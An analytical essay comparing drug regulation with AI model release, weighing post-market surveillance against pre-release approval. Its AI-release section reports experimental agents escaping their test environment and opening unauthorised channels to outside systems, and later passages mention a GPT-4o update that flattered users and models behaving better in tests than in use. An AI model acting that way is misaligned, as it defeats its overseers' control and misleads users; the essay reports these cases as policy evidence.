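# Post-market surveillance as a substitute for pre-release review: drugs and AI models compared

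## How medicines and AI models are reviewed before release and watched afterwards

Post-market surveillance means collecting evidence of harm from a product already in use, and acting on that evidence. A pre-release gate is a review that a product must pass before release, whether by a government agency, an outside assessor or the maker. Medicines go through both. Regulators require years of trials before a drug goes on sale, and then doctors, patients, companies and regulators look out for harms that the trials missed. AI models go through a shorter and largely voluntary version of the same process. Several AI developers argue that this process should rely on post-market surveillance, because real use reveals problems that no test before release can find.

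Since the 1930s, drug regulators have worked on how much a maker should have to prove before release if someone can watch the product afterwards and withdraw it when it does harm. Their experience applies only partly to AI, because drugs and AI models reach the public by different routes.

### A medicine's path

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medicines before they can be sold, and also before the first human trial. A developer must submit animal data, manufacturing information and a study plan, and FDA reviewers then have 30 days to let the trial begin or put it on hold, which they rarely do. Three phases of trials follow, and *Step 3*, the FDA's public guide to clinical research, gives typical figures for them.

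| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the acute side effects | About 70% |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | First evidence of efficacy, more on side effects | About 33% |
| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug benefits a specific population | 25 to 30% |

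Multiplying the rates in the last column shows that only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase I make it through phase III. Phase III also supplies most of the safety data, because its trials are larger and longer than the earlier ones.

The developer then files a new drug application, which needs adequate data from two large controlled trials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, FDA staff consider whether the drug is safe and effective in its proposed use, whether the label is appropriate, and whether the factory can make the same pure product every time. The agency can approve the drug outright or with conditions, such as further trials or limits on distribution.

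*Step 5*, the FDA's guide to monitoring drugs after approval, says it is impossible to have complete safety information when a drug is approved. One reason is that even the largest trials enrol only thousands of patients, as *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* points out, while millions may go on to take the medicine. FDA slides on drug safety note that trials often leave out people at complex stages of a disease, and that the only evidence for a drug that patients will take for years may be a trial lasting weeks or months.

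Surveillance therefore starts at approval. For medicines it is usually called pharmacovigilance, though *Tools and Innovations in Pharmacovigilance*, from the World Health Organization (WHO), lists "post-marketing surveillance" among several other names. Part of it is planned research through phase IV studies, which are done after a medicine is approved, either because the maker promised them or because the regulator required them. They typically enrol several thousand patients. According to *Assist With Monitoring Safety*, from the US research centre NCATS, they aim to find rare adverse effects and study long-term risks and benefits in patients covered by the medicine's label, rather than patients selected under a trial's entry rules.

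Much of the rest depends on spontaneous reports, which are reports of suspected harm that a doctor, patient or other user sends in unprompted. The current international definition, in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), excludes anything that a company gathers through an organised scheme such as a trial or a market survey. To count, a report needs at least a suspect medicine, an event, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. Companies must pass on urgent reports within 15 calendar days.

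*The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa* cites a study by Lester and colleagues, which found that spontaneous reports, such as these letters and web forms, contributed to 52% of the FDA's safety changes to drug labels in 2010, while clinical trials contributed to 16%. The South African paper also notes that few people send such reports, and that many are incomplete or inaccurate. The FDA has added a system called Sentinel, which searches insurance claims and electronic health records for safety problems without waiting for someone to report them.

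A report establishes only a suspicion that a medicine caused harm. The European guideline separates an adverse event, which is anything bad that happens to a patient after taking a medicine, from an adverse reaction, where a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility. To tell coincidence from cause, investigators need the background rate, which is how often the harm would occur among the same people without the product. Suppose one person in a thousand develops a heart condition each year, and a million people of average risk take a new drug for a year. About a thousand will develop the condition even if the drug is harmless. If 1,500 do, the drug may have caused 500 of the cases, but a doctor looking at one patient could not tell whether that case was among them. WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification* describes background rates as crucial to monitoring vaccine safety, and WHO has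 published protocols for estimating them in poorer countries.

When the evidence is strong enough, the regulator usually changes the label. The Spanish medicines agency issued almost a hundred safety alerts over seven years, according to *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency*. The most common result was a change to the product information, and about one alert in ten ended with the drug's withdrawal. Withdrawal can come years after release. The painkiller Vioxx, the best-known case, had been on sale in the United States for five years when its maker withdrew it in 2004.

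### An AI model's path

To build an AI model, developers collect and filter enormous quantities of text, images and other material, then spend weeks or months training a network on it. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside the network. A further round of training makes the raw model useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes developers alternating at this stage between training and testing until the results meet their specifications. Drug trials have no close parallel, since a company does not normally redesign the molecule during a phase III trial.

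The developer's own staff often use a model before anyone else does. Meanwhile, the developer runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do and how it tends to behave, and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make it misbehave. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes reports from pilot use and from monitoring of internal deployment in a system card, the safety document published with a model. The same card covers outside red-teaming and a live bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws. METR, an independent evaluation group, also did testing for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

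Usually the developer decides whether the results are good enough. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which set the threshold before the release of GPT-6 Astra, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Astra met the threshold. OpenAI still released it in September 2026, with stronger protections against misuse and against harmful actions by the model itself, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* explains. This is a true pre-release gate, but unlike in drug review, the company that wanted to sell the product also wrote the standard and judged whether its safeguards were enough.

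The developer then releases the model in one of two forms. A hosted model runs on computers that its provider controls, so the provider can log, change or cut off access. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release one-directional because a company can publish a hosted model's weights later but cannot take published weights back.

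The form of release also determines which safeguards apply. Claude Fable 5, for example, runs with filters called classifiers, which detect requests about cyberattacks and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore found that Fable 5 performed much like the older model in tests of cyber skill. Such filters run on the host's machines. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without them, so a reviewer can learn little about the weights alone from tests of a model with its filters.

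After release, a host can log use, gather complaints, retrain the model, tighten a filter or roll back to an earlier version. Outsiders get less complete information. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) sort it into three kinds: where companies have built a model into their products, how people use those products, and what harm results. Some developers publish anonymised usage statistics, and public databases collect incidents, but Ziosi and colleagues find that this information-sharing is largely voluntary and weakly standardised. AI has no cross-company, cross-country equivalent of the 15-day drug report with its four required fields.

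### Where the comparison breaks

The provider of a hosted AI model can see how it is used and change it within hours, but a drug maker can do neither once its tablets leave the factory, because it does not know who takes them. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* (Coca, Coca-Asensio and Esteban Bueno, 2022) describes a recall that went badly at the American company Winthrop. On 24 December 1940, Winthrop's analysts confirmed that a batch of its antibacterial sulfathiazole contained a sedative, but the company did not alert the FDA. On 19 March 1941, an FDA official in Boston found that three girls had fallen into comas after taking sulfathiazole. Around 120,000 contaminated tablets were in circulation.

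Hosting would have solved the problem of recalling Winthrop's tablets, but not the problem of a company that kept quiet. Tse and colleagues also note that providers still have a limited view of what people actually do with a model's output. A drug company generally needs FDA approval to change a medicine's formulation, strength or label, whereas a host can push a new version to every user at once, after as much or as little testing as it likes. A quick fix can introduce a new fault, so Tse and colleagues want developers to re-test the affected parts of a system after any material change. A developer that releases a model's weights openly can no longer see how the model is used or control it. In some ways this is worse than Winthrop's position, because copies of a file, unlike tablets, do not run out.

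Drugs and AI models also differ in whom they harm. With few exceptions, a drug affects only the person who takes it, so the patient who bears the risk also hopes to benefit. Thalidomide, which harmed children in the womb, was one exception. A model's user can harm other people who never agreed to any risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* documents the use of AI for scams, blackmail, non-consensual intimate images and cyberattacks.

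This makes surveillance harder. A patient with chest pains knows which medicines they take, but someone who has lost their savings to a fraudulent message cannot tell which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all. The fraudster knows but has every reason to keep quiet. Spontaneous reports, the mainstay of drug safety, will therefore miss many harms of this kind. A background rate is also hard to establish because, according to the same report, systematic data on how common and severe such crimes are remain limited. The provider's own logs are therefore a main source of evidence, but they exist only for hosted models.

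The remaining difference is when each product can first affect people or systems. A drug affects no one until someone takes it, and in the United States the FDA reviews the trial plan before the first volunteer takes a dose. An AI model can affect outside systems before it is released. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity research at OpenAI, experimental AI agents (models set up to pursue goals using software tools) got around their restrictions, opened unauthorised communication channels and reached systems outside the test environment. eWeek's article *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the activity affected parts of OpenAI's infrastructure and some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Review or surveillance that began at release would have come too late to stop it.

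In response to such incidents, OpenAI tightened the isolation of Astra and similar models during development. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Still, AI has no general counterpart to the FDA's 30-day review before human trials. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that some researchers suspect companies may largely lack internal rules for that decision.

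### Substitute or complement

Monitoring is a substitute for pre-release review when the maker can release a product with little proof, watch it, and correct or withdraw it if harm appears. It is a complement when the product must pass review and then be monitored as well. A developer who installs excellent logging may therefore test less only if monitoring is a substitute. If it is a complement, the logging makes the product safer, but the developer must still complete every test.

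American drug law treats pre-release review and post-market surveillance as complements. The regulation on new drug applications, quoted in a study of the FDA by the AI Now Institute, a research group on AI policy, has two stated purposes: a thorough review that lets safe and effective drugs through and keeps the others out, and an effective system for surveillance of the drugs on the market. Each also makes the other more useful. Ziosi and colleagues describe monitoring after release partly as comparing what happened with what the earlier risk analysis predicted, which a developer who skipped that analysis cannot do.

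Yet medicine also allows post-market checks to replace some pre-release review. The FDA has four expedited routes to approval, and 60% of new drugs in 2019 used at least one of them, according to the AI Now Institute. Some of these routes allow the agency to judge a drug by a surrogate end point, a quick measure used in place of a slower one, such as tumour shrinkage instead of cancer remission. If the FDA also requires a trial after approval, part of the proof comes after the drug goes on sale. The drug still needs approval before sale, but can get it with less evidence.

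In AI, too, most parties support some mix of review before release and monitoring afterwards. Tse and colleagues, who favour open weights in many cases, recommend analysis before development and before release, as well as monitoring afterwards. Two leading sets of guidance, from the US standards agency NIST and from the European Union, call for both evaluations and monitoring. OpenAI tested Astra against the company's own threshold before releasing it to the public. The parties disagree about how far monitoring can replace testing, for which models and against which harms.

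## The case for releasing early and learning from use

OpenAI releases one model after another and uses what it learns from real use to make the next one safer, an approach it calls iterative deployment. The company gave its reasons in two posts about two years apart, and its argument now depends mainly on a claim added in the second.

OpenAI published *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) soon after releasing GPT-4, which it had spent more than six months testing and adjusting before release. The company endorsed rigorous evaluation before release, but wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict every good use of a model or every abuse of it. It therefore released systems to a steadily wider group of people, and offered its strongest models through its own services, where it could watch for misuse and act on it. It added that society needs time to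 adjust to more capable AI, and that people contribute more to the debate about AI once they have used it.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 gave it some evidence that misuse is hard to predict before release. When the company opened the model to outside developers in 2020, it worried most about political disinformation, and it designed its rules and detection work around the risks it had predicted. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors who wanted to use GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of generated text because it expected propagandists to want long articles, but a pilot study found that such limits had little effect on violations of its rules. The company could count only the misuse it caught, and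 it ended the paper by asking what kinds of incident it was still failing to detect.

The later post, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), added an argument about how AI progresses. OpenAI said it used to expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all intellectual work at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. A developer who expects a jump can only prepare by treating today's weak systems with more caution than their power seems to call for. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems instead. In that case, developers learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one in use, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

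Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. No test before release can reveal every use and abuse of a model.
2. AI improves in steps small enough that lessons from one model carry over to the next.
3. People and institutions need time, and some experience of the technology, to adapt to it.
4. So it is safer to release models in succession, with safeguards, and correct them along the way than to hold them back for one large release.

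The case for early release depends mainly on premise 2, that the next model will differ only a little from one that millions of people have already used, so any surprises should be small. Premise 1 on its own supports caution just as well, since a developer who cannot foresee what people will do with a model has a reason to hesitate before releasing it. Premise 3 helps only if people have time to adapt to each new model before the next one arrives.

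Even if capability grows smoothly, harm may rise suddenly once capability passes a threshold. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues similarly that a jump smaller than one from useless to all-powerful can make precautions that worked on one model fail on the next. He thinks several of OpenAI's releases, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1, may already have been such jumps. He supports iterative deployment only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

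OpenAI grants some of this. In the same 2025 post, it called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also foresaw models whose risks outweigh their benefits. It might limit such models to trusted users, or keep them in-house and release only the tools the models had developed. The disagreement is therefore about how a developer would recognise such a model in time.

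### The quarrel over GPT-2

OpenAI gave GPT-2 as an example of its earlier, excessive caution. This language model, from February 2019, could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. OpenAI withheld the full model for fear of misuse, then released a partial version and, months later, the full one. Many researchers at the time thought the fears were exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

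Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in the GPT-2 discussions and was first author of the company's GPT-3 lessons. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reports that Brundage accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of the GPT-2 release. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, so Brundage considered the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. Brundage said that none of the caution had rested on expecting a sudden jump.

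Brundage has the stronger argument about the past. OpenAI later launched GPT-3 as a private beta, and in 2023 it was still promising to widen access step by step. As Mowshowitz points out, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages to find out whether the fears of abuse were justified while it could still stop, so the fact that the abuse never came doesn't count against the decision.

How people interpret OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 affects who bears the burden of proof. If the decision was a mistake, iterative deployment comes to mean releasing every model unless someone can show that it is dangerous. If it was an early use of iterative deployment, developers using that method sometimes hold a model back because they suspect it is dangerous. Brundage feared that OpenAI was moving towards the first interpretation, under which critics would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before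 anyone acted. He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, had a more practical doubt. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often, with minor changes each time, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from one another. This at least provides a way to test premise 2, because the larger the change between two models, the less a developer can rely on the older model's record instead of checking the newer one.

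### The cost of waiting

The other main argument for early release is that people go without a drug or model while it is under review. This argument became topical on 6 May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an executive order on how to evaluate advanced AI. He said companies would release models after they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026).

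*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay written in reply, uses the FDA as a cautionary example. A regulator can make two mistakes, approving a bad product or withholding a good one. The public sees the victims of a bad drug but not the patients who die waiting for a good one, whom the essay places in an "invisible graveyard", so officials who want to avoid blame will wait too long. The essay argues that the loss could be greater with AI, because one general-purpose model may help with medical scans, drug discovery and cyber defence, and a review would delay all these uses at once. Review would also favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers.

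A former FDA commissioner has described the incentive for drug regulators to be overcautious. Sam Kazman's *Deadly Overcaution* (Competitive Enterprise Institute, 1990) quotes Alexander Schmidt, who said he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count.

Critics of the FDA most often cite the beta-blockers, a family of heart and blood-pressure drugs. The agency approved the first, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Britain, and then took years to review newer ones. Donald Kennedy, FDA commissioner in the late 1970s, said the agency had wanted long-term animal studies first because it suspected some beta-blockers of causing tumours. The pharmacologist William Wardell replied that one of the delayed drugs, practolol, could have been saving 10,000 American lives a year.

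In October 1988, more than a thousand AIDS patients and activists demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental treatments. The patients had an unusually strong case because they were dying of a disease with only one approved drug and were asking to take the risk themselves. Kazman lists the reforms of those years, including new ways for patients to get promising drugs before final approval. The FDA still required review before approval, but it gave some patients early access while trials continued.

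The White House did not follow Hassett's suggestion either. President Trump signed an order on AI on 2 June 2026, and White House adviser David Sacks said it "expressly forbids" a new licensing scheme (NewsBusters, *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026).

### Where the death estimates come from

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman made the first serious attempt to measure the effects of a 1962 law that required companies to show that a new drug works, not only that it is safe. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021) reports his estimate that the law cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16. After allowing for the useless drugs that the law kept out, he put the net cost to patients at the equivalent of a 5 to 10% tax on prescriptions.

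That figure is monetary and assumes the law caused the whole decline. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, shared Peltzman's low opinion of the FDA but noted that the decline had begun some months before the law took effect and that other countries saw a similar one. Peltzman also measured the value of drugs by their sales, but worthless medicines have often sold very well.

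Gieringer tried to count lives instead. The method was to take the fall in American death rates between 1950 and 1977 for diseases such as high blood pressure, stroke and pneumonia, and ask doctors and pharmacologists how much of it was due to new drugs. They put it at 50 to 102 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people by the end of the period. Spread over 27 years and a population of about 200 million, this means that a one-year delay to every new drug would cost 37,000 to 76,000 lives per decade. Gieringer then scaled the result to the FDA's actual approval times, which averaged 8 to 19 months for important drugs, and arrived at 21,000 to 120,000 lives per decade. (The lowest figure leaves out tuberculosis, because the main drugs for it predate 1950.)

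Gieringer compared this with the harm that the FDA had prevented, which he estimated at 5,000 to 10,000 deaths and serious injuries per decade, based on drug disasters in other developed countries.

Gieringer's estimate openly relies on large guesses. Gieringer admits that most of the lives it counts were saved by drugs from before 1962, when FDA delays were short. Doctors also made little use of blood-pressure drugs for many years after the first approvals, so earlier approval might not have saved patients correspondingly earlier. The estimate counts the harm from the whole time the FDA took, but it counts the benefit only as how much better the United States did than countries with looser rules. The result can support an argument for a faster FDA, but it is little evidence for having none. On the other hand, Gieringer left out non-fatal illness and every drug that companies gave up on because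 approval cost too much, and both omissions make the estimate too low.

Estimates for single drugs are easier to check. Gieringer and Kazman both multiplied the lives a drug could save in a year by the length of the delay.

| Drug and use | Lives per year | Delay counted | Claimed cost in lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timolol (a beta-blocker), to prevent second heart attacks | 6,500 to 10,000 | 7 months, from published trial to approval | 4,000 to 5,800 |
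| The same | 6,500 to 10,000 | 7 years, from the first clinical evidence for beta-blockers | 45,000 to 70,000 |
| Streptokinase, to dissolve clots in heart attacks | 11,000 | 2 years, from application to approval | 22,000 |
| Misoprostol, to prevent stomach ulcers from painkillers | about 9,400 to 18,800 | 9½ months, from application to approval | 8,000 to 15,000 |

All four calculations assume that the drug reaches every patient who could benefit. Kazman has a fair answer to the objection that no drug does so in its first months. A review delays all later growth in use, so the level of use reached after a year on the market would also have come 9½ months sooner. But that level may still leave out many patients who could benefit, so these figures are better read as upper limits. The seven-year timolol figure has a further problem, because the results of the trial that established the benefit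 were not yet available for most of those years. Doctors could also have prescribed propranolol for the same purpose, as Gieringer says in a footnote, though most were reluctant to use it in a way the FDA had not approved.

Some of the numbers grew as people repeated them. Kazman estimated that 8,000 to 15,000 lives were lost during the whole misoprostol review. A passage on Econlib (2017) treated that as a yearly figure and multiplied it by several years of delay to get between 20,000 and 50,000 deaths. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) credits Gieringer with an estimate in the hundreds of thousands, a total that requires the upper end of his range over more than one decade. The *Cato Handbook for Congress* attributes 119,000 deaths to a seven-year delay to beta-blockers, citing the pharmacologist Louis Lasagna but giving no method. That is 17,000 a year, well above the FDA's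 own estimate for timolol. The essay against an FDA for AI gives a more restrained figure of "tens of thousands per decade", which is about what Gieringer found.

The best evidence comes from a 1992 law under which drug companies paid fees and the FDA met deadlines in return. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated the economic gain from the faster access that followed, which it converted to 180,000 to 310,000 years of life saved. It put the harm from drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons at 56,000 years of life at most. Even the lowest estimate of the gain was about three times the highest estimate of the loss. That is a strong case for reviewing drugs quickly, but the drugs still went through review.

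### What carries over to AI

Delaying drugs does kill people, probably thousands in the worst cases, and anyone who proposes pre-release review for AI should account for that harm. But much of the delay in the drug literature came from trials to prove that a drug works. Hassett spoke only of safety, and a safety review of an AI model need not take nearly as long as the ten years of a drug's development. OpenAI's six months with GPT-4 is a closer guide to the likely wait.

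The two arguments for early release are also in tension. If each model is only slightly better than the last, as OpenAI's argument requires, users who wait three months for a new one lose little, because they still have the old one. A model so much better that a three-month wait would be a disaster is a large step, so the lessons of the old model are a poorer guide to it. A standing three-month review would still keep users three months behind, and that loss would add up over the years, but it differs in kind from leaving a heart patient with no treatment.

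Both arguments also rest on the assumption that the failures of an early release will be small, that someone will notice them, and that the maker can fix them. The GPT-3 misuse met all three conditions, and so did the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in 2025 after it made the model flatter its users. Both models were hosted, and OpenAI noted that its lessons from GPT-3 were most relevant to hosted models.

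Medicines have often failed the second condition. Gieringer's own list of drug disasters shows how long the response delay, the time from the first harm to the end of exposure, can be. In the 1960s a concentrated asthma inhaler killed some 3,500 children in Britain and elsewhere. Doctors linked deaths to the drug in 1964, but the first public warnings came three years later. In Japan the diarrhoea drug clioquinol crippled or blinded thousands of people over more than a decade before the government banned it. Practolol, the drug that Wardell said could save 10,000 lives a year, led to about 1,000 injury claims in Britain, and its side effects came to light only after 250,000 patient-years of use. The benefit Wardell described may still outweigh those injuries. Gieringer doubts that any test before sale would have exposed the inhaler's danger, because it did harm when patients overused it.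 These cases fit OpenAI's first premise, since real use revealed harms that trials had missed, but the process took years.

Gieringer wanted to replace compulsory approval with "informed choice". Companies could sell unapproved drugs with a plain warning, patients would decide whether to take them, and better surveillance would reveal harms sooner. Kazman proposed much the same. This plan is at least coherent for most drugs, but warning the user of an AI model doesn't protect other people the user may harm.

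## The case for approval before release

In October 1957 the West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. In November 1961 doctors publicly linked it to missing or shortened limbs in newborns, and Grünenthal withdrew it. By then it had harmed about 10,000 children, most of them in Europe, and many died in infancy. The United States had only 17 cases, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models.

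The American number is so low because the FDA did not let the drug go on sale. The company Merrell applied in September 1960, and the application went to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, Merrell could start selling the drug. Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was too thin and asked for more, which restarted the 60 days. She kept doing this for more than a year, while the company pressed her for a decision, until the news from Europe settled the matter.

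Kelsey had the power to refuse because of a law passed after an earlier disaster, which *Certified Safe* also describes. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. Reports of deaths arrived about a month later, and the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who recovered the 234 gallons that remained. That was quick for a recall, but more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug.

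Congress responded to thalidomide with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962, which required companies to show in clinical trials that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA had 180 days to decide, and a drug could no longer go on sale just because that time had run out. Thalidomide had entered the country when Merrell, without needing the FDA's permission, sent tablets to more than a thousand American doctors to try on their patients. Those tablets caused some of the 17 cases. The reform closed this gap, and it is the origin of the FDA's review of trial plans before the first volunteer takes a dose.

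### How far thalidomide supports a gate

Thalidomide is the strongest example for requiring approval before release because it comes close to an experiment. In the same years, most European governments let companies sell the drug and waited for reports of harm, while the FDA demanded evidence first. Europe had hundreds of times as many injured children. Surveillance is also least suited to this kind of harm, because the injuries were permanent, the children had not chosen to take the drug, and the response took about four years.

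Kelsey did not foresee the birth defects. Her main worry was nerve damage, which a British doctor had reported in patients who took the drug for a long time. She later asked Merrell to show that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, but she had no evidence that it wasn't. Her refusals delayed approval until that evidence came from birth defects in Europe, where the drug was already on sale. If every country had waited as the FDA did, Merrell might eventually have sent Kelsey enough data on adults to win approval. The protection that review provides also depends on the regulator. Canada's regulator also reviewed new drugs before release, but it allowed thalidomide on to the market in 1961.

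The FDA kept thalidomide off the US market under a 1938 law that required review only for safety. Congress added the requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. That requirement accounts for much of the delay that critics of the FDA complain about, but it was not needed to keep thalidomide out. One can therefore accept thalidomide as a good argument for safety review and still think that the 1962 law went too far.

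### Proposals for an AI gate

In *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023), Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher at the Florida Institute of Technology, imagined a company called XPharma whose drug has known dangers. XPharma announces that "gradual iterative deployment" is the best way to deal with those dangers, and that people should start taking the drug now to get a feel for the future. Mizrahi argued that no one would take XPharma seriously, so no one should accept the same words from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

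The parody works well against OpenAI's argument that people need experience of AI to adapt to it, since nobody takes a risky drug to get used to it. It is less fair to gradual release, because drug trials also expand gradually, from a few dozen people to hundreds and then thousands. Unlike gradual AI releases, though, drug trials have volunteers who have agreed to the risk, a comparison group, and a regulator who can stop the trial. Mizrahi wanted AI companies to run similar tests on informed volunteers. These could show whether a chatbot makes its users anxious or gives them bad medical advice, but they would reveal little about fraud, because fraudsters would not enrol.

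The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, sets out a fuller scheme in *Safe before sale* (2023), based on interviews with 20 experts and a literature review. The scheme draws mainly on how the FDA regulates Class III medical devices, the highest risk category. The institute judged foundation models (general-purpose models on which other companies build products) to be at least as complex as these devices and more novel. Under its proposals, developers would tell regulators about large training runs in advance, and each foundation model would need approval before going on the market, with audits by outsiders. Products built on the model for high-risk uses would need further approval.

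The institute did not expect approval before release to catch every problem. FDA reviewers assess a device for a narrow context, which a general-purpose model lacks, so the institute thought AI might need more monitoring after release than devices do. Seven of its 16 recommendations fall under monitoring after release, including an ombudsman for complaints and a duty on developers, deployers and hosting sites to restrict or retire a model that proves harmful. The institute also wanted a regulator funded at least as well as those for aviation or nuclear power. Britain's aviation regulator has revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff.

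In a memo on a meeting of experts on the FDA and AI policy, the AI Now Institute gave a reason to require approval before release even if regulators also need strong powers afterward. A regulator has the most power over a company just before approval, because the company cannot sell the product until it satisfies the regulator. Once the product is on the market, the FDA can still order studies and seek recalls, but the experts saw a significant drop in both its ability to act and its record of success. By then the company is earning money from the product and has customers who want to keep it.

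Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that pre-release approval also affects how companies behave with products already on sale. Drug companies make more from new medicines than from old ones, so even a profitable company will need the regulator's goodwill for its next application. Companies also run more tests than they otherwise would, because the regulator's standard is likely to be higher than their own. The AI Now Institute considers the information from these tests as valuable as the safety of any one product. Before the FDA existed, outsiders knew little about how drugs worked, and the agency's demands made companies pay for the research.

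Advocates of approval disagree about what a regulator should approve. The AI Now Institute's memo concludes that FDA-style review suits a finished application, such as a tool for reading medical scans, where someone can check whether it does its job safely. It warns that listing every possible harm from the underlying base model in advance may be impossible, and suggests that regulators might learn more there from how finance handles systemic risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute would require approval mainly for the base model, on the grounds that its risks spread to every product built on it. A model that can find and exploit software flaws is dangerous in any application, so requiring approval only for applications would miss the risk that most worried the US government in 2026.

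*Certified Safe* would start the review even earlier. Its scheme follows the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft, and applies to any model whose planned training would use more than a set amount of computing power:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, estimates how its abilities will grow and shows that its security is adequate. The regulator then authorises the training run.
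2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a card that states how the developer may deploy it and what the developer must do to keep it safe afterwards.

The early start mainly protects against theft, since a finished model is in effect one computer file, and whoever copies it has the whole product. It would also have given a regulator some say over OpenAI's experimental agents before they broke out of their test environment in July 2026. Unapproved use inside a company is one of five problems that *Certified Safe* leaves open. Two of the others are more basic. Nobody has yet written a full list of the requirements a safe model must meet, or designed reliable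 experiments to test each one.

The scheme's main evidence is the safety record of American airlines, which had two deaths between 2010 and 2024. Maintenance rules, pilot training and crash investigations also contributed to that record. The FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before it crashed twice outside the United States, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators worldwide then grounded it.

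### Why drug-style approval may fit AI badly

Carpenter and Ezell offer the most careful criticism of these proposals. Neither opposes approval in principle, and Daniel Carpenter has written a history of the FDA. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing and a veto that depends on the results, and they ask what has made it workable in medicine.

Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, so the experiences of thousands of patients are evidence about one product. An AI model keeps changing. Its developer or a customer can train it further or connect it to software that lets it act on its own, and either step can change how dangerous it is. A regulator would have to decide which changes make a new product that needs a new review, and whether an incident with one version counts as evidence about another. The overly flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025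 was an update to a model already in use, so a review required only for new models would not have applied to it.

Drug reviewers also know which harms to look for. Liver damage, for example, has been studied for decades, and they can recognise it and estimate how often a drug will cause it. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can estimate how likely AI's known dangers are, and they expect others that nobody has yet imagined. They compare red-teaming to the stress tests that financial regulators use to see whether an institution would survive a crisis. Such tests took place before the 2008 crash, but none included a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model may also behave better during a test than in use.

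This objection is strong against a review that consists of a fixed list of tests, but weaker against the kind Kelsey conducted. No one was checking for missing limbs in 1960, yet she could withhold approval from thalidomide without identifying that harm, because Merrell had to prove the drug safe and had not done so. A regulator with that power can act under deep uncertainty, but it needs to know what evidence would be enough, or it will never approve anything. A drug reviewer can ask for a larger or longer trial, while there is no agreed equivalent yet for a general-purpose model.

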